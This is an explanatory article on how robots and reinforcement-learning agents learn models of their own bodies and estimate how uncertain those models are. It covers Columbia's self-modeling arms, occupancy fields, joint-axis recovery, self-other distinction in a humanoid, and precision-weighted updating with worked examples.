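# Self-modeling robots and reinforcement-learning agents that learn uncertain models of their own bodies

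## What a body self-model is and what precision means

A self-modeling robot learns a model of its own body by moving and recording what happens. This self-model covers the body's shape, how the joints connect its parts, and what the motor commands do. For most robots, engineers instead write the model from the design drawings. Hoffmann (2020) explains in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* that an industrial arm ships with the model already in its controller, and at most a calibration routine adjusts it later. This works until wear, repair or damage makes the robot differ from its drawings. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) expect this problem to grow as robots work with less human maintenance.

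Hoffmann's examples include a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built in 2006. It searched for its own body layout by comparing the results of its real movements with simulated ones. A mostly separate line of work trains software agents to predict their own future states, actions or errors.

### One robot arm

Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson of Columbia University published a clear example of a body self-model in 2019. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) is the university's account of the work. The robot was an arm with four joints and a gripper, and it started with no description of its own geometry. It moved at random, which roboticists call motor babbling, and recorded about a thousand trajectories of a hundred points each. A neural network then trained on these recordings for less than 35 hours. In effect, the trained network takes commands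 and predicts the position of the hand. Early versions were badly wrong, but the final one matched the real arm to within about four centimeters.

A function like this lets a robot test a movement before making it. If the arm has to drop a ball into a cup, software can run thousands of candidate commands through the self-model and send the motors only the one whose predicted hand position is closest to the cup. In the Columbia tests, the arm picked up objects and put them in a receptacle every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps. When it relied on the self-model alone for the whole task, with no outside feedback, it succeeded 44 percent of the time, presumably because small errors add up when nothing corrects them. Kwiatkowski compared working without feedback to picking up a glass of water with your eyes closed.

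The researchers measured the four-centimeter error by comparing the self-model with the physical arm. A self-model can have such an error without containing any estimate of it. Whether a robot can make that estimate itself is a separate, harder question.

### What different self-models predict

A kinematic self-model describes the body's geometry, meaning how joint angles determine where the parts of the body end up, and leaves out forces. In the handwritten version that Hoffmann explains, four numbers (two lengths and two angles) describe each link of the arm. These numbers give a transformation from one joint to the next, and multiplying the transformations in order from the base outward gives the position of the hand. The calculation also needs the current joint angles, which sensors in the joints supply. This sensing of one's own posture from within is called proprioception. A robot can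 be wrong about its lasting body model, which includes facts such as the length of the forearm, or about its momentary body state, such as how far the elbow is bent.

Learned kinematic models also differ in how much of the body they cover. Predicting only the hand's position is enough for reaching across open space. In a crowded workspace the elbow may hit something, so Chen and colleagues trained a network that takes the joint angles and any point in space and predicts whether the body would occupy that point.

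A forward model predicts the result of an action before the system takes it. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, define it as a model that, like the body, turns a motor command (such as torques at a robot's joints or muscle tensions) into a movement. An inverse model turns a desired movement into the command that would produce it. Forward models are easier to learn because the system can sense the result of every movement but is never given the ideal command. The difference between the predicted and sensed results, called the prediction error, serves as the training signal. For a slow arm whose motors reliably reach their target angles, a kinematic model is nearly enough to serve as a forward model. It isn't enough for a running robot, whose movement also depends on momentum and friction.

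Some systems predict their own choices. Many of these come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, observes a situation, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent adjusts its policy, which is its way of picking actions, to collect more reward over time. It may control a physical robot, a simulated body, or a video game character with no joints. It can also learn to predict which action it will take three steps from now, or how large its error will be. Training changes the policy but not the geometry of a robot's arm, so a model of the agent's choices, unlike a body model, can go out of date without anything breaking.

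### The body schema

Brains may hold something comparable, which the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes called the body schema in 1911. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a sensorimotor representation of the body's structure and position that allows a person to move. Many later writers contrast it with the body image, a looser term for how people perceive, think about and feel about their bodies. Infants seem to build the schema by exploring, and even fetuses touch their own mouths and feet, which are among their most sensitive parts. This resembles motor babbling, but we shouldn't infer much from the resemblance. Hoffmann repeats other researchers' verdict that the field is in a "chaotic state of affairs", since body schema and related terms cover many observations without identifying a particular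 mechanism. A conventional robot model is also far more explicit than anything biologists have found. It contains a number for the length of the forearm, whereas an octopus may reach well without anything in its nervous system that represents the length of its arm.

### Noise, model uncertainty and precision

If a camera finds the hand three centimeters from where the self-model predicted, part of the error may be noise, such as play in the gears or jitter in the camera, which would still be there if the arm repeated the same command a hundred times. More data shows how large the noise is but doesn't remove it. Another part may come from model uncertainty. For example, if the arm has hardly ever moved with its elbow fully bent, many different self-models may fit the recordings equally well but predict different hand positions in that posture. A few movements with the elbow bent would resolve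 that uncertainty. Machine-learning papers call noise aleatoric uncertainty and model uncertainty epistemic uncertainty. A robot needs to distinguish them because it should respond to model uncertainty by trying the movement and to noise by averaging several readings.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the line between noise and model uncertainty depends on how the problem is described, so a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, gear play looks random in a recording that holds only joint angles, but some of it becomes predictable if the recording also includes the direction from which each joint arrived.

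*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) identifies a sharper flaw. Model uncertainty is usually defined as whatever more data will remove, and the paper proves that this definition fails when all the data come from the wrong place. The proof uses a hidden coin flip. All the training observations come from location A, where outcomes are unrelated to the flip. The goal is to predict the outcome at location B, which is the result of the flip. A million observations at A leave exactly one bit of uncertainty about B, and a single observation at B removes it. Similarly, a robot arm could move at random for a year with its wrist locked and learn nothing about how the wrist turns. "More data" therefore has to mean data from the right movements. A robot has an advantage over a program that trains on a fixed dataset because it can make those movements.

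Precision is a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. If a camera's readings of the hand's position have a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, their variance is 1 and their precision is 1. If position estimates from the joint sensors have a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, their variance is 4 and their precision is 0.25. Precise readings can still be wrong, for example if a crooked camera mount shifts them all five centimeters to the left.

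A reliable signal should correct a model more than an unreliable one because its own error is less likely to explain a mismatch with the model's prediction. If the camera is rarely off by more than a few millimeters, the three-centimeter gap probably comes from the self-model, which should move most of the way toward the camera's reading. If the camera is often off by five centimeters, a three-centimeter gap would be expected even with a perfect self-model, and correcting for it would only copy the camera's noise into the model. The reliability of the prediction also matters. A prediction confirmed by a thousand movements should change less than one based on three. The relative precision of the model and the signal determines the gain, which is the share of the prediction error that goes into the correction.

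Human perception seems to work in roughly this way, according to evidence reviewed in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024). In the rubber hand illusion, a person looks at a fake hand lying next to their own hidden one, comes to feel that the fake hand is theirs, and judges their real hand to be closer to the fake one than it is. Bayesian models explain this by the fact that vision usually locates a hand more precisely than proprioception does, so the seen position pulls the felt one toward it.

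The same review stresses that precision must itself be estimated, because a raw signal doesn't indicate how reliable it is. This estimate can be wrong independently of everything else. If a robot overestimates the precision of its camera, it will treat noise as information, while too much confidence in its self-model will make it keep planning with that model after its body has changed.

### The question and four tests

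Some theories of the self give precision a much larger role. The best known come from active inference, a theory that owes much to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that perception and action both work to reduce precision-weighted prediction error. An organism can revise a prediction or move so that the prediction comes true. Precision applies to plans as well as sensations, and *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) describes the precision of a plan as an agent's confidence that it will produce the states the agent expects. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, argues that subjective experience depends on such estimates. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, link expected precision to whether people can notice that their own mind is constructing an experience.

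A robot that estimates the uncertainty of its body model seems to have something like precision on predictions about itself. Does that estimate play the role these theories give to precision, or does it only share their mathematics? Do language models lack such an estimate because they have no body to learn about through random movement?

"Embodied self-precision" is a working label, not an established term. It means a system's own estimate of how reliable its predictions about itself are. The system gains this estimate by acting with its body, and the estimate changes what it learns or does. The nearest phrase in the literature is probably "bodily precision", from a 2016 paper by Vivien Ainley and colleagues that *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) cites. That phrase is narrower because the 2016 paper deals with interoception, the sensing of the body's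 internal condition. Four tests make the label specific enough to check.

SUBJECT requires that the estimate concern the system's own body or behavior and be distinguishable from uncertainty about the surroundings. When a walking robot slips, the cause may be a bent leg or a wet floor, and an estimate that reacts identically to both shows only that something is wrong. Forward models offer a way to separate the two causes. They predict the results of the robot's own commands, so any difference between the prediction and the outcome may have an outside source. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, report that researchers consider this ability a prerequisite for the human sense of agency, the experience of being the author of one's movements. But the method relies on the forward model being right. After damage, prediction errors caused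 by the robot's own body are mixed with those caused by the wet floor.

TRACKING is the test of whether the estimated uncertainty rises when the self-model is wrong or the body changes. A robot fails it if a joint breaks and its confidence stays the same. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) reviews a heartbeat-tapping experiment that offers a rough human parallel. Healthy participants gave signals from the heart more precision when they held their breath, but a group of patients did not. The researchers had to infer those precisions by fitting a model to behavior. With a robot, one can usually read the estimate directly from the software and see how it changes when the body is deliberately damaged.

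A self-model is harder to test when it predicts the agent's own choices. In a comment on Clark's essay *Expecting Ourselves*, Tad Zawidzki observed that a person whose expectation about himself fails can either revise the expectation or change the habit that made it fail. The same is true of an agent that predicts its own actions, so if its errors shrink, its self-model may have improved or its behavior may just have become more predictable.

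To pass USE, the uncertainty estimate has to change learning or action. A robot passes if it chooses its next movement to reduce the uncertainty, or avoids a maneuver whose outcome it can't predict well, but fails if it only logs the uncertainty and moves exactly as before. Active inference includes a more specific claim about how precision should affect behavior. In *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition* (2020), an agent with a precise prior expectation tends to keep its intention and change the world, while an agent with an imprecise one tends to give up the intention.

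The fourth test, STAKES, is in dispute. It requires that the predictions concern keeping the system itself going, as an animal's predictions about its temperature or blood sugar do. Deane's theory includes this requirement, because the precision that matters in it is precision on control over such outcomes. Clark leans the same way, and suggests that a machine might begin to have a sense of things mattering once it predicts its own physiological state together with the world. Most robots fail this test without any need for an experiment. Missing a cup, for example, doesn't threaten a robot arm's continued operation. Prescott and colleagues note that research on robot interoception is largely lacking, in part because a robot has no breathing or digestion to regulate. Battery charge is an obvious candidate for a robot's equivalent of blood sugar, but it isn't clear that a charge reading would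 satisfy anyone who takes STAKES seriously. The test is essential for those who tie selfhood to staying alive, but those who think a minimal self consists in owning and controlling a body can drop it. A robot's result on STAKES therefore has to stay separate from its results on SUBJECT, TRACKING and USE.

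## Learning a body's shape and movement from cameras and joint sensors

The builders of a robot have to decide what its self-model should output. The model could predict the position of a single part, such as the hand, or the whole region of space the body fills. It could also recover the axes around which the joints turn, which is closer to how an engineer would describe the body. The choice affects what data the robot has to collect, what it can do afterward, and which of its mistakes people are likely to notice.

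### The position of the hand

The self-model of Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 arm had the simplest output, the position of the hand. It learned from random movements that served no particular task, so it wasn't tied to one. Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn* reports that the arm used the same self-model, with no further training, to write the word "hi" with a marker.

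The researchers then simulated an injury by replacing one of the arm's standard parts with a 3D-printed piece that made the arm longer and changed the angle of the gripper. According to Evarts, the robot detected the change, retrained its self-model and went back to picking up and placing objects with little loss of performance. It collected the new data as before, by moving at random. With a handwritten model, someone would have had to measure the new part.

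A robot that has to keep its balance needs to predict more than its hand's position. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, trained a fuller forward model for several simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The model took the robot's current state and an action and predicted the next state: the position and speed of every motor, the body's velocity in three directions, and how far the body was tilting. Each robot took up to 100,000 random actions. Training minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual states, both over single steps and over sequences of 100 steps. The long sequences matter because planning requires predictions many steps ahead.

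A reinforcement-learning agent then practiced walking entirely inside the self-model, and the policy it learned also worked in the original simulator. For the humanoid, a self-model trained on only 3,000 recorded steps produced a policy that walked as well as one trained for a million steps in the simulator. The agent could also learn to jump without new recordings, since the researchers only had to change the reward. The data savings shrink as the self-model is given more recordings. Ordinary training needed 526 times as much data to match a humanoid self-model trained on 1,000 recorded steps, but only ten times as much to match one trained on 100,000.

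A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If a command moves a foot one centimeter half the time and five centimeters the other half, the best prediction is three centimeters, the same as if the foot always moved exactly three. The output doesn't indicate how much the outcomes vary, or whether the robot has tried the command a thousand times or never. Kwiatkowski and Lipson's simulated robots therefore have no estimate of model uncertainty. The published accounts of the physical arm don't describe one either.

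### The space the body fills

To model the whole arm, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed five depth cameras around it, four at the sides and one overhead. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible point, so software could merge the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The arm moved to random postures, and the researchers stored its four joint angles with the point cloud for each one. They collected 7,888 such pairs from the real arm. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports that the whole process took about three hours, but at the figure of around eight seconds per pair in the researchers' paper, collecting the data alone would take more than seventeen.

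The resulting network is an occupancy field, which predicts from the joint angles whether the body fills a given point in space. Its actual output is a signed distance, which is zero on the body's surface and has opposite signs inside and outside. The cameras supply only points on the surface, so the network has to learn the other values indirectly. Training penalizes nonzero values where the cameras recorded the surface and values close to zero elsewhere. It also penalizes values that don't change as a true distance would, by one centimeter for every centimeter moved straight toward or away from the surface.

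Once trained, the model needs only joint angles, not cameras. It is 1.1 megabytes and matches the real arm to within about one percent of the size of the workspace. To make the arm touch a ball, the software starts from thousands of random postures and evaluates the model at points on the ball's surface. It then adjusts the joint angles step by step until those values approach zero, which means the arm's surface has met the ball. This takes about three seconds and works with any part of the arm.

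Learning the whole shape also helped the model locate the hand. A network that reused the part of the model that processes joint angles predicted the hand's position with an error of about 0.5 centimeters. The same architecture trained from scratch on the hand alone had an error of 1.3 centimeters. A harder test required the arm to reach a ball without hitting a block 20 centimeters wide. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard planner that used the self-model to check for collisions found 95 paths that it classed as safe, of which 92 were actually safe.

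The occupancy field also helped to diagnose damage. The researchers unplugged the data cable of one motor, which left that joint stuck at 90 degrees. The difference between the predicted and observed shapes jumped, which signaled a change. The software then searched for the joint angles whose predicted shape best fitted what the cameras saw. The best-fitting angle for that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever command the motor received, which pointed to a broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the hand, the inferred angles agreed with the commands, which pointed to a change in shape. In both cases, about 50 new observations and eight minutes of further training made the self-model match the body again. The method assumes that only one of the two kinds of change has happened, and the researchers left combinations for later work.

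Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment for one small arm. In *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning*, Schulze and Lipson (2023) trained a similar field for a seven-joint arm without depth data. They used ordinary images labeled with the camera's position and the joint angles, and the error was about two percent of the workspace. Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson later published a version that needs only one camera. According to *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025), that method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, so using it in a cluttered room takes an extra step to isolate the robot and remove noise.

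Soft robots are hard to simulate, and a network with a different output may suit them. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes one that learns how each visible point on a robot moves in response to motor commands. The network trains on random movements recorded by several cameras, but afterward a single camera is enough to control the robot, at about twelve updates per second.

### The axes of the joints

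An occupancy field contains the arm's kinematics only implicitly, so engineers can't look up where the elbow's axis lies, and standard control software can't use the field directly in its equations. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) recovers the axes explicitly. It describes each joint by a screw axis, which is the line a rotating joint turns around or the direction a sliding joint moves in. The axes then give the position of every part, as they do in a handwritten model.

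To find a joint's axis, the robot turns that joint and holds the others still while an outside camera tracks a marker on the hand. Between 6 and 25 recorded hand poses per joint are enough. Everything beyond the moving joint turns as one rigid piece, so the movement between two poses depends only on the axis and the angle, not on how the marker is attached to the hand.

The axis of rotation can then be calculated geometrically. Let R be the rotation between the two poses and t the accompanying shift. A rotation leaves the direction of its own axis unchanged, so the axis direction ω satisfies Rω = ω. Points on the axis don't move, so any such point p satisfies Rp + t = p. Solving these equations for all the recorded poses by least squares gives the axis without training a neural network. Separately, camera images provide a cloud of small colored blobs that shows what the robot looks like.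 Each blob moves with one of the robot's links.

This robot starts with more information than the Columbia arms did. Chen and Tan specify which joint follows which, and they provide calibrated cameras and outlines of the robot. The resulting model works with ordinary control methods. A short formula uses the joint axes to calculate how a small turn of any joint changes the hand's position, and a simulated four-legged robot used such formulas to walk about 25 centimeters.

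On a real six-joint arm, the self-model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimeters, compared with 11.7 for the manufacturer's model calibrated on the same observations. But when the arm reached without feedback, its median miss on the 12 targets it tried with both models was 6.0 millimeters with the self-model and 4.8 with the manufacturer's. Twelve targets on one arm are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that more accurate prediction doesn't guarantee more accurate reaching.

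Another of Chen and Tan's experiments bears on whether a robot can judge its own self-model. They built two models of a simulated arm that were identical except for their joint axes, which came from images in one model and from measured hand poses in the other. The two models' images were almost equally good, differing by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, but the average error in the hand's position was 34.19 millimeters with the image-based axes and 2.49 millimeters with the pose-based axes. Changing the background from white to black was enough to reverse which model's images scored better.

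The same thing happened when the software used the models to plan movements. For each model, it found joint angles that put the predicted hand position within about 0.03 millimeters of the target, but the executed movements missed by 7.6 millimeters with the image-based axes and 2.3 millimeters with the other axes. A robot that judged its self-model by how well it matched the camera images, or by how close the predicted hand position came to the target, would have trusted the less accurate model about as much as the more accurate one.

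Chen and Tan's method produces a single best estimate of each axis, with no measure of uncertainty. The researchers found that errors grew when they added artificial noise to simulated measurements, but the robot itself has no estimate of its own error.

### Which body is its own

In all this work the robot is either alone in view or already separated from its surroundings. If a person or a second robot is standing nearby, the software has to identify which body to model before it has a body model to use. Pablo Lanillos, Jordi Pages and Gordon Cheng studied this problem in 2020 with a robot that learned in front of a mirror. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, used a fixed camera facing a humanoid robot about 1.3 meters tall with 29 joints. They gave the robot no information about what it looked like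 or which of two visible bodies was its own.

The method relies on proprioception. The robot's joint readings at any moment should match the posture of one body in the current image, but they are unlikely to match a body in an image from another moment, because the robot usually moves between the two. The joint readings therefore establish that the robot's body is somewhere in the current frame, but not which body it is.

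Ready-made segmentation software first extracts the outline, or mask, of each body. The program then shifts and rescales the masks to reduce the information carried by a body's position and size in the image. One neural network turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for each mask. To score how similar a posture and a mask are, the program multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

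The program then blends the two masks' lists, giving far more weight to the one with the higher score. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.79, for example, the higher-scoring mask gets about 97 percent of the weight. Training adjusts both networks so that the joint readings match the blend from their own frame better than the blends from the other 31 frames in the batch. This is contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell true pairs from false ones. Over thousands of frames, the robot's own mask comes to score higher, because the other body moves independently of the robot's joints and its posture can't show which frame the readings came from.

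Accuracy depended on the strong weighting. When the researchers changed one setting to give the two masks nearly equal weight, accuracy on their validation frames fell from 99.69 to 68.84 percent.

Chen, Gao and colleagues trained and tested the method separately on 25,667 real frames with a human next to the robot and 9,000 simulated frames with two identical robots. They also gave the task to four vision-language models (language models that also accept images). Each model received the scene and the joint angles and had to choose between the two bodies, so guessing would be right half the time.

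| Method | Robot and human | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained matching | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Trained matching with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The result with two robots is stronger evidence than the result with a robot and a human, where the networks could have learned what a robot looks like and ignored the joint readings. Appearance doesn't help when both bodies are the same. However, the researchers made the two-robot frames by pairing separately simulated postures, and they haven't yet tested two real robots side by side. The method processes one frame at a time and makes little use of where each body stands, so it would presumably fail if the second robot copied the first one's posture.

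The scores show that the four vision-language models couldn't reliably work out from a list of joint angles which body the angles described. None of them had trained on the task, whereas the matching networks had trained on thousands of frames of this robot. Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that a system has to learn the correspondence between joint angles and bodies from experience. But they didn't train a vision-language model on the same frames, so the comparison doesn't show whether one could learn it too.

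Some scores are also odd. GPT-5.5 did worse than chance in the human scenes, where recognizing a robot should have been enough, while the much smaller LLaVA scored 77 percent. The scores may depend as much on how the researchers presented the question as on any ability to relate joint angles to a body.

The selected masks then train the self-model, which is again an occupancy field. Its inputs are the joint angles, the body's position and orientation, a point in space and a viewing direction. It outputs the density, which is how solid the body is at that point, and how visible the point is from that direction. A single ordinary camera records outlines without depth, so the program learns from pixels rather than a measured surface. It follows the line of sight through each pixel, combines the densities along the way and predicts whether the pixel belongs to the robot. Training minimizes the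 squared difference between this prediction and the selected mask.

To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. The self-model scored 0.902, the same as a model trained on perfectly labeled masks.

They also deliberately replaced some of the robot's masks with the other body's. With 90 percent correct masks, the overlap score was 0.867, and a faint image of the other body began to appear in the self-model. The score was 0.716 at 70 percent, 0.522 at 60 percent and only 0.107 at 50 percent. It probably collapses at 50 percent because minimizing squared error pulls each prediction toward the average of the masks. A pixel inside the robot's outline therefore ends up near 0.9 when 90 percent of the masks are correct and near 0.5 when half are. The overlap score counts a pixel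 as part of the body only above 0.5, so the outline breaks up when half the masks are wrong.

With the good masks, the self-model could guide movement, though coarsely. The robot reached toward a small lamp on a table and came within 100 millimeters, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 attempts. When the lamp stood behind a board with a round hole 200 millimeters across, 10 of 14 planned arm movements reached it. The robot could also imitate a person's whole-body poses, but only while it was held up, because the self-model covers geometry but not gravity or contact.

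### Occupancy values and model uncertainty

An occupancy value is the model's prediction of whether a point is inside the robot's body, and it doesn't show how reliable that prediction is. The two are easy to confuse. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe their field as predicting the probability that a point belongs to the body. In Columbia Engineering's account, Lipson describes the earlier arm's image of itself as a "gently flickering cloud" around the body, which suggests uncertainty about the body's edges. Values between 0 and 1 can come from blurred edges or, as with the spoiled masks, from contradictory training data.

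Model uncertainty may not show in the output at all. The network returns a value for any input, so even if the arm has never fully bent its elbow, the network will predict a forearm in that posture, possibly with sharp edges. Signed distances have the same problem. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the 95 paths that their planner had classed as safe, and three failed. Nothing in the self-model's output had distinguished those three from the rest.

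*Stochastic Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions for Safe Motion Planning* (2023) presents a network that takes a robot's joint angles and a noisy reading of a point's position, and outputs the mean distance to each link with a standard deviation. A planner can use this to keep farther away from obstacles that its sensors locate poorly. But the standard deviation covers sensor noise and not model uncertainty, so it wouldn't show that the robot's model of its own arm was wrong.

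The humanoid's similarity scores come closest to an estimate of confidence. A small gap between the two masks' scores could be a sign that the robot might be looking at the wrong body. The researchers used the scores only to weight and choose masks, and they don't report whether mistakes were more common when the gap was small. Even if mistakes were more common then, the gap would only indicate how reliably the robot identifies its own body, not how well it models that body's shape or movement. So none of these robots has an estimate of its body model's reliability to which we could apply the tests of SUBJECT, TRACKING and USE.

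Learning is also slower without such an estimate. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that their arm might need less data if it chose informative postures instead of random ones, but a signed distance doesn't indicate which postures those would be.

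## Estimating how uncertain the body model is

The simplest way to estimate a self-model's error is to store a standard deviation with each value and update both after every measurement.

### One link

Suppose a self-model puts an arm's forearm at 0.30 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A camera then measures 0.36 meters, and the camera's readings have a standard deviation of 0.02. The prediction error is 0.06 meters. The gain is the model's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

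gain = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0004) = 0.86

The estimated length rises by 0.86 × 0.06 meters, from 0.30 to 0.352. Its variance falls by 86 percent from 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.019 meters. This is slightly more precise than the camera alone because the old estimate still contributes a little information.

The same calculation is shorter with precisions. The model starts with a precision of 400, and the camera has a precision of 2,500. Precisions add, so the new estimate has a precision of 2,900. The gain is the camera's share of that total, 2,500 / 2,900, a calculation called precision weighting. The same reading would have changed a more certain self-model much less. With a starting standard deviation of 0.01 meters, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have risen only to 0.312 meters.

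The new standard deviation depends on the two old ones but not on the reading. If the camera had measured 0.60 meters, the estimate would have jumped to 0.56, still with a standard deviation of 0.019. That reading would have been 0.30 meters from the model's prediction, although the uncertainties of the model and camera together implied a typical gap of about 0.05 meters. The standard deviation shrinks with every reading, even when the readings contradict the model. To detect a bent link, the software needs a separate check that compares the prediction error with its expected size.

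### A whole arm

A camera usually sees only the hand, whose position depends on every link and joint at once. Martinez-Cantin, Lopes and Montesano (2010), in *Body Schema Acquisition through Active Learning*, extended the update to this case with a method called recursive least squares. It estimates a list of parameters: for each joint, the direction of its axis and a point on that axis. A covariance matrix P takes the place of the single variance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the parameters, and the other entries record which errors tend to occur together. The matrix H contains how far the predicted hand position would shift if each parameter changed slightly, and R is the variance of the camera's noise. The gain is then

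K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹

The term HPHᵀ converts uncertainty about the body into uncertainty about where the camera will see the hand, so the formula again compares the model's variance with the total variance. If the body has one parameter and the camera measures it directly, H is 1 and K is 0.86, as in the forearm example.

When a body model has several parameters, how much a reading reduces their uncertainty depends on the arm's posture. Suppose an arm has two links, each with an estimated length of 0.30 meters and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the joint angles are known. If the arm is straight, the hand's distance from the shoulder gives only the sum of the two lengths. One reading from the same camera reduces each standard deviation to 0.037 meters. More straight-arm readings could not bring it below 0.035, because a longer upper arm with a shorter forearm would put the hand in the same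 place. If the elbow is bent at a right angle, each of the hand's two coordinates gives one length, and a single reading reduces both standard deviations to 0.019 meters.

The new P doesn't depend on the reading, so software by Martinez-Cantin and colleagues can calculate it for any candidate posture before the arm moves. For the arm's next posture, it picks the one that would give P the smallest trace. The trace is the sum of P's diagonal entries, which equals the parameters' total expected squared error. To find that posture, the software divides the range of joint angles into boxes, tests the center of each, and subdivides the most promising ones. This took about 0.3 seconds for a 12-joint arm.

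The researchers first tested the method on a simulation of Baltazar, a humanoid torso with a six-joint arm and two cameras in its head. In 20 runs of a thousand readings each, every method soon predicted the hand's position well, but the estimated joint axes could still be wrong. Similarly, a model of the two-link arm with two wrong lengths that add up to the right total predicts the hand's position perfectly until the elbow bends. Estimates of the axes converged faster and more accurately with chosen postures than with random ones, partly because learning from random postures sometimes got stuck on a wrong solution.

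The real Baltazar learned the parameters of only the first four of its six joints. Its cameras could follow the marker on its hand through only a small region, and turning the wrist moved the marker too little to stand out from the noise. For those four joints, the estimates converged after fewer than 80 chosen postures, compared with about 600 random ones. A gradient method, which corrects the parameters without tracking their uncertainty, still hadn't converged after 2,000.

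These figures come from one run and depend on the initial estimate, which was wrong by 45 degrees in each orientation angle and by an average of 0.4 meters per dimension in the positions of the axes. When the researchers doubled those errors, learning took 250 chosen postures or 1,400 random ones.

The error bars are harder to trust. H treats the hand's position as changing in proportion to each parameter, which is a good approximation for small errors but not for errors of 45 degrees. The researchers partly compensated by adding variance to P, which improved learning but limits how accurate the final estimate can be. They also set the variance of the camera's noise to 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. In their measurements, 90 percent of the camera's errors were within 5 centimeters, which suggests a standard deviation nearer 3 centimeters. So the size of the error bars partly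 reflects tuning. The paper reports how fast the estimates converged, but not how often the true axes lay within the error bars.

### Local models and Gaussian processes

Recursive least squares requires someone to specify the number and order of the arm's joints. *Adaptive Body Scheme Models for Robust Robotic Manipulation* (Sturm, Plagemann and Burgard, 2008) presents a method that learns this structure too. An outside camera tracked markers on seven parts of an arm about 1.2 meters long while the arm moved at random. The software then learned local models, each of which uses some of the joint commands to predict one part's position relative to another.

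Each local model is a Gaussian process, which keeps the recorded examples and predicts the result of a new command by combining their results, giving the most weight to examples from similar commands. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small near the recorded commands and grows with distance from them. Unlike an occupancy field, it would give a wide error bar for a posture the arm had never tried.

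A Gaussian process doesn't need a formula for the arm's geometry, but its calculations become slow when there are many examples. A local model that depends on several joints also needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

The software also has to find out which local models describe real joints. It rejects a model if the average prediction error over the latest 15 readings exceeds three standard deviations of the camera's noise, which was 150 millimeters or 45 degrees in these experiments. It then connects all the parts by combining the remaining models into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, giving priority to models that depend on few commands. On a simpler two-joint arm, after about 15 readings, the network predicted the positions of the parts more accurately than the camera could measure them.

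Dividing the body into local models lets the software locate a change. When the researchers put a different tool in the gripper, the local model for the tool began to make large errors, but the models for the other joints remained valid, so the software replaced only the failed model. The first replacement left out the command to the sixth joint and had wide error bars. A second one that included this command fitted well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point about context applies here, because the apparent noise in the first replacement was predictable from the omitted command.

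In 20 trials with a blocked joint, the arm took an average of 16.5 readings to regain a valid self-model. When the joint jammed again in the same position, the arm took an average of 0.65 readings, because the software had kept the earlier replacement model.

But the threshold is so coarse that if the tool slipped by five centimeters, the average error could stay below 150 millimeters indefinitely. The alarm also comes from the prediction error, not the Gaussian process's own error bar. Once the process's settings are fixed, that error bar has the same weakness as P because it depends on where the robot has collected data, not on whether new data agree with the model.

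Sturm and colleagues planned movements using only the most likely body structure, which they found sufficient for most tasks. Their error bars therefore leave out the possibility that this structure is wrong. They point out that a robot could instead average its predictions over several possible structures, but it would then have to weigh the risks of each movement under every one of them. Bongard's four-legged robot did keep several rival models of its body. Sturm and colleagues also had trouble adding up uncertainties along the arm. In a 2012 chapter, *Body Schema Learning*, they report that estimating the hand's variance directly from the training data was more reliable than combining the variances of the local models.

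### Checking the error bars

Error bars are calibrated if they contain the true value at the stated rate, such as 90 percent of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the estimate. For the forearm after its first measurement, that interval is from 0.321 to 0.382 meters. To check calibration, researchers collect many such intervals and count how many contain the true value. If only 60 percent do, the model is overconfident. If all of them do, the intervals are wider than necessary, and a robot that relies on them will be too cautious.

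A robot has only one forearm, so its length provides only one test of the model's uncertainty estimates. Researchers therefore check many predictions, such as the hand's position in hundreds of postures, or add known errors to the joint readings and see whether the software recovers them.

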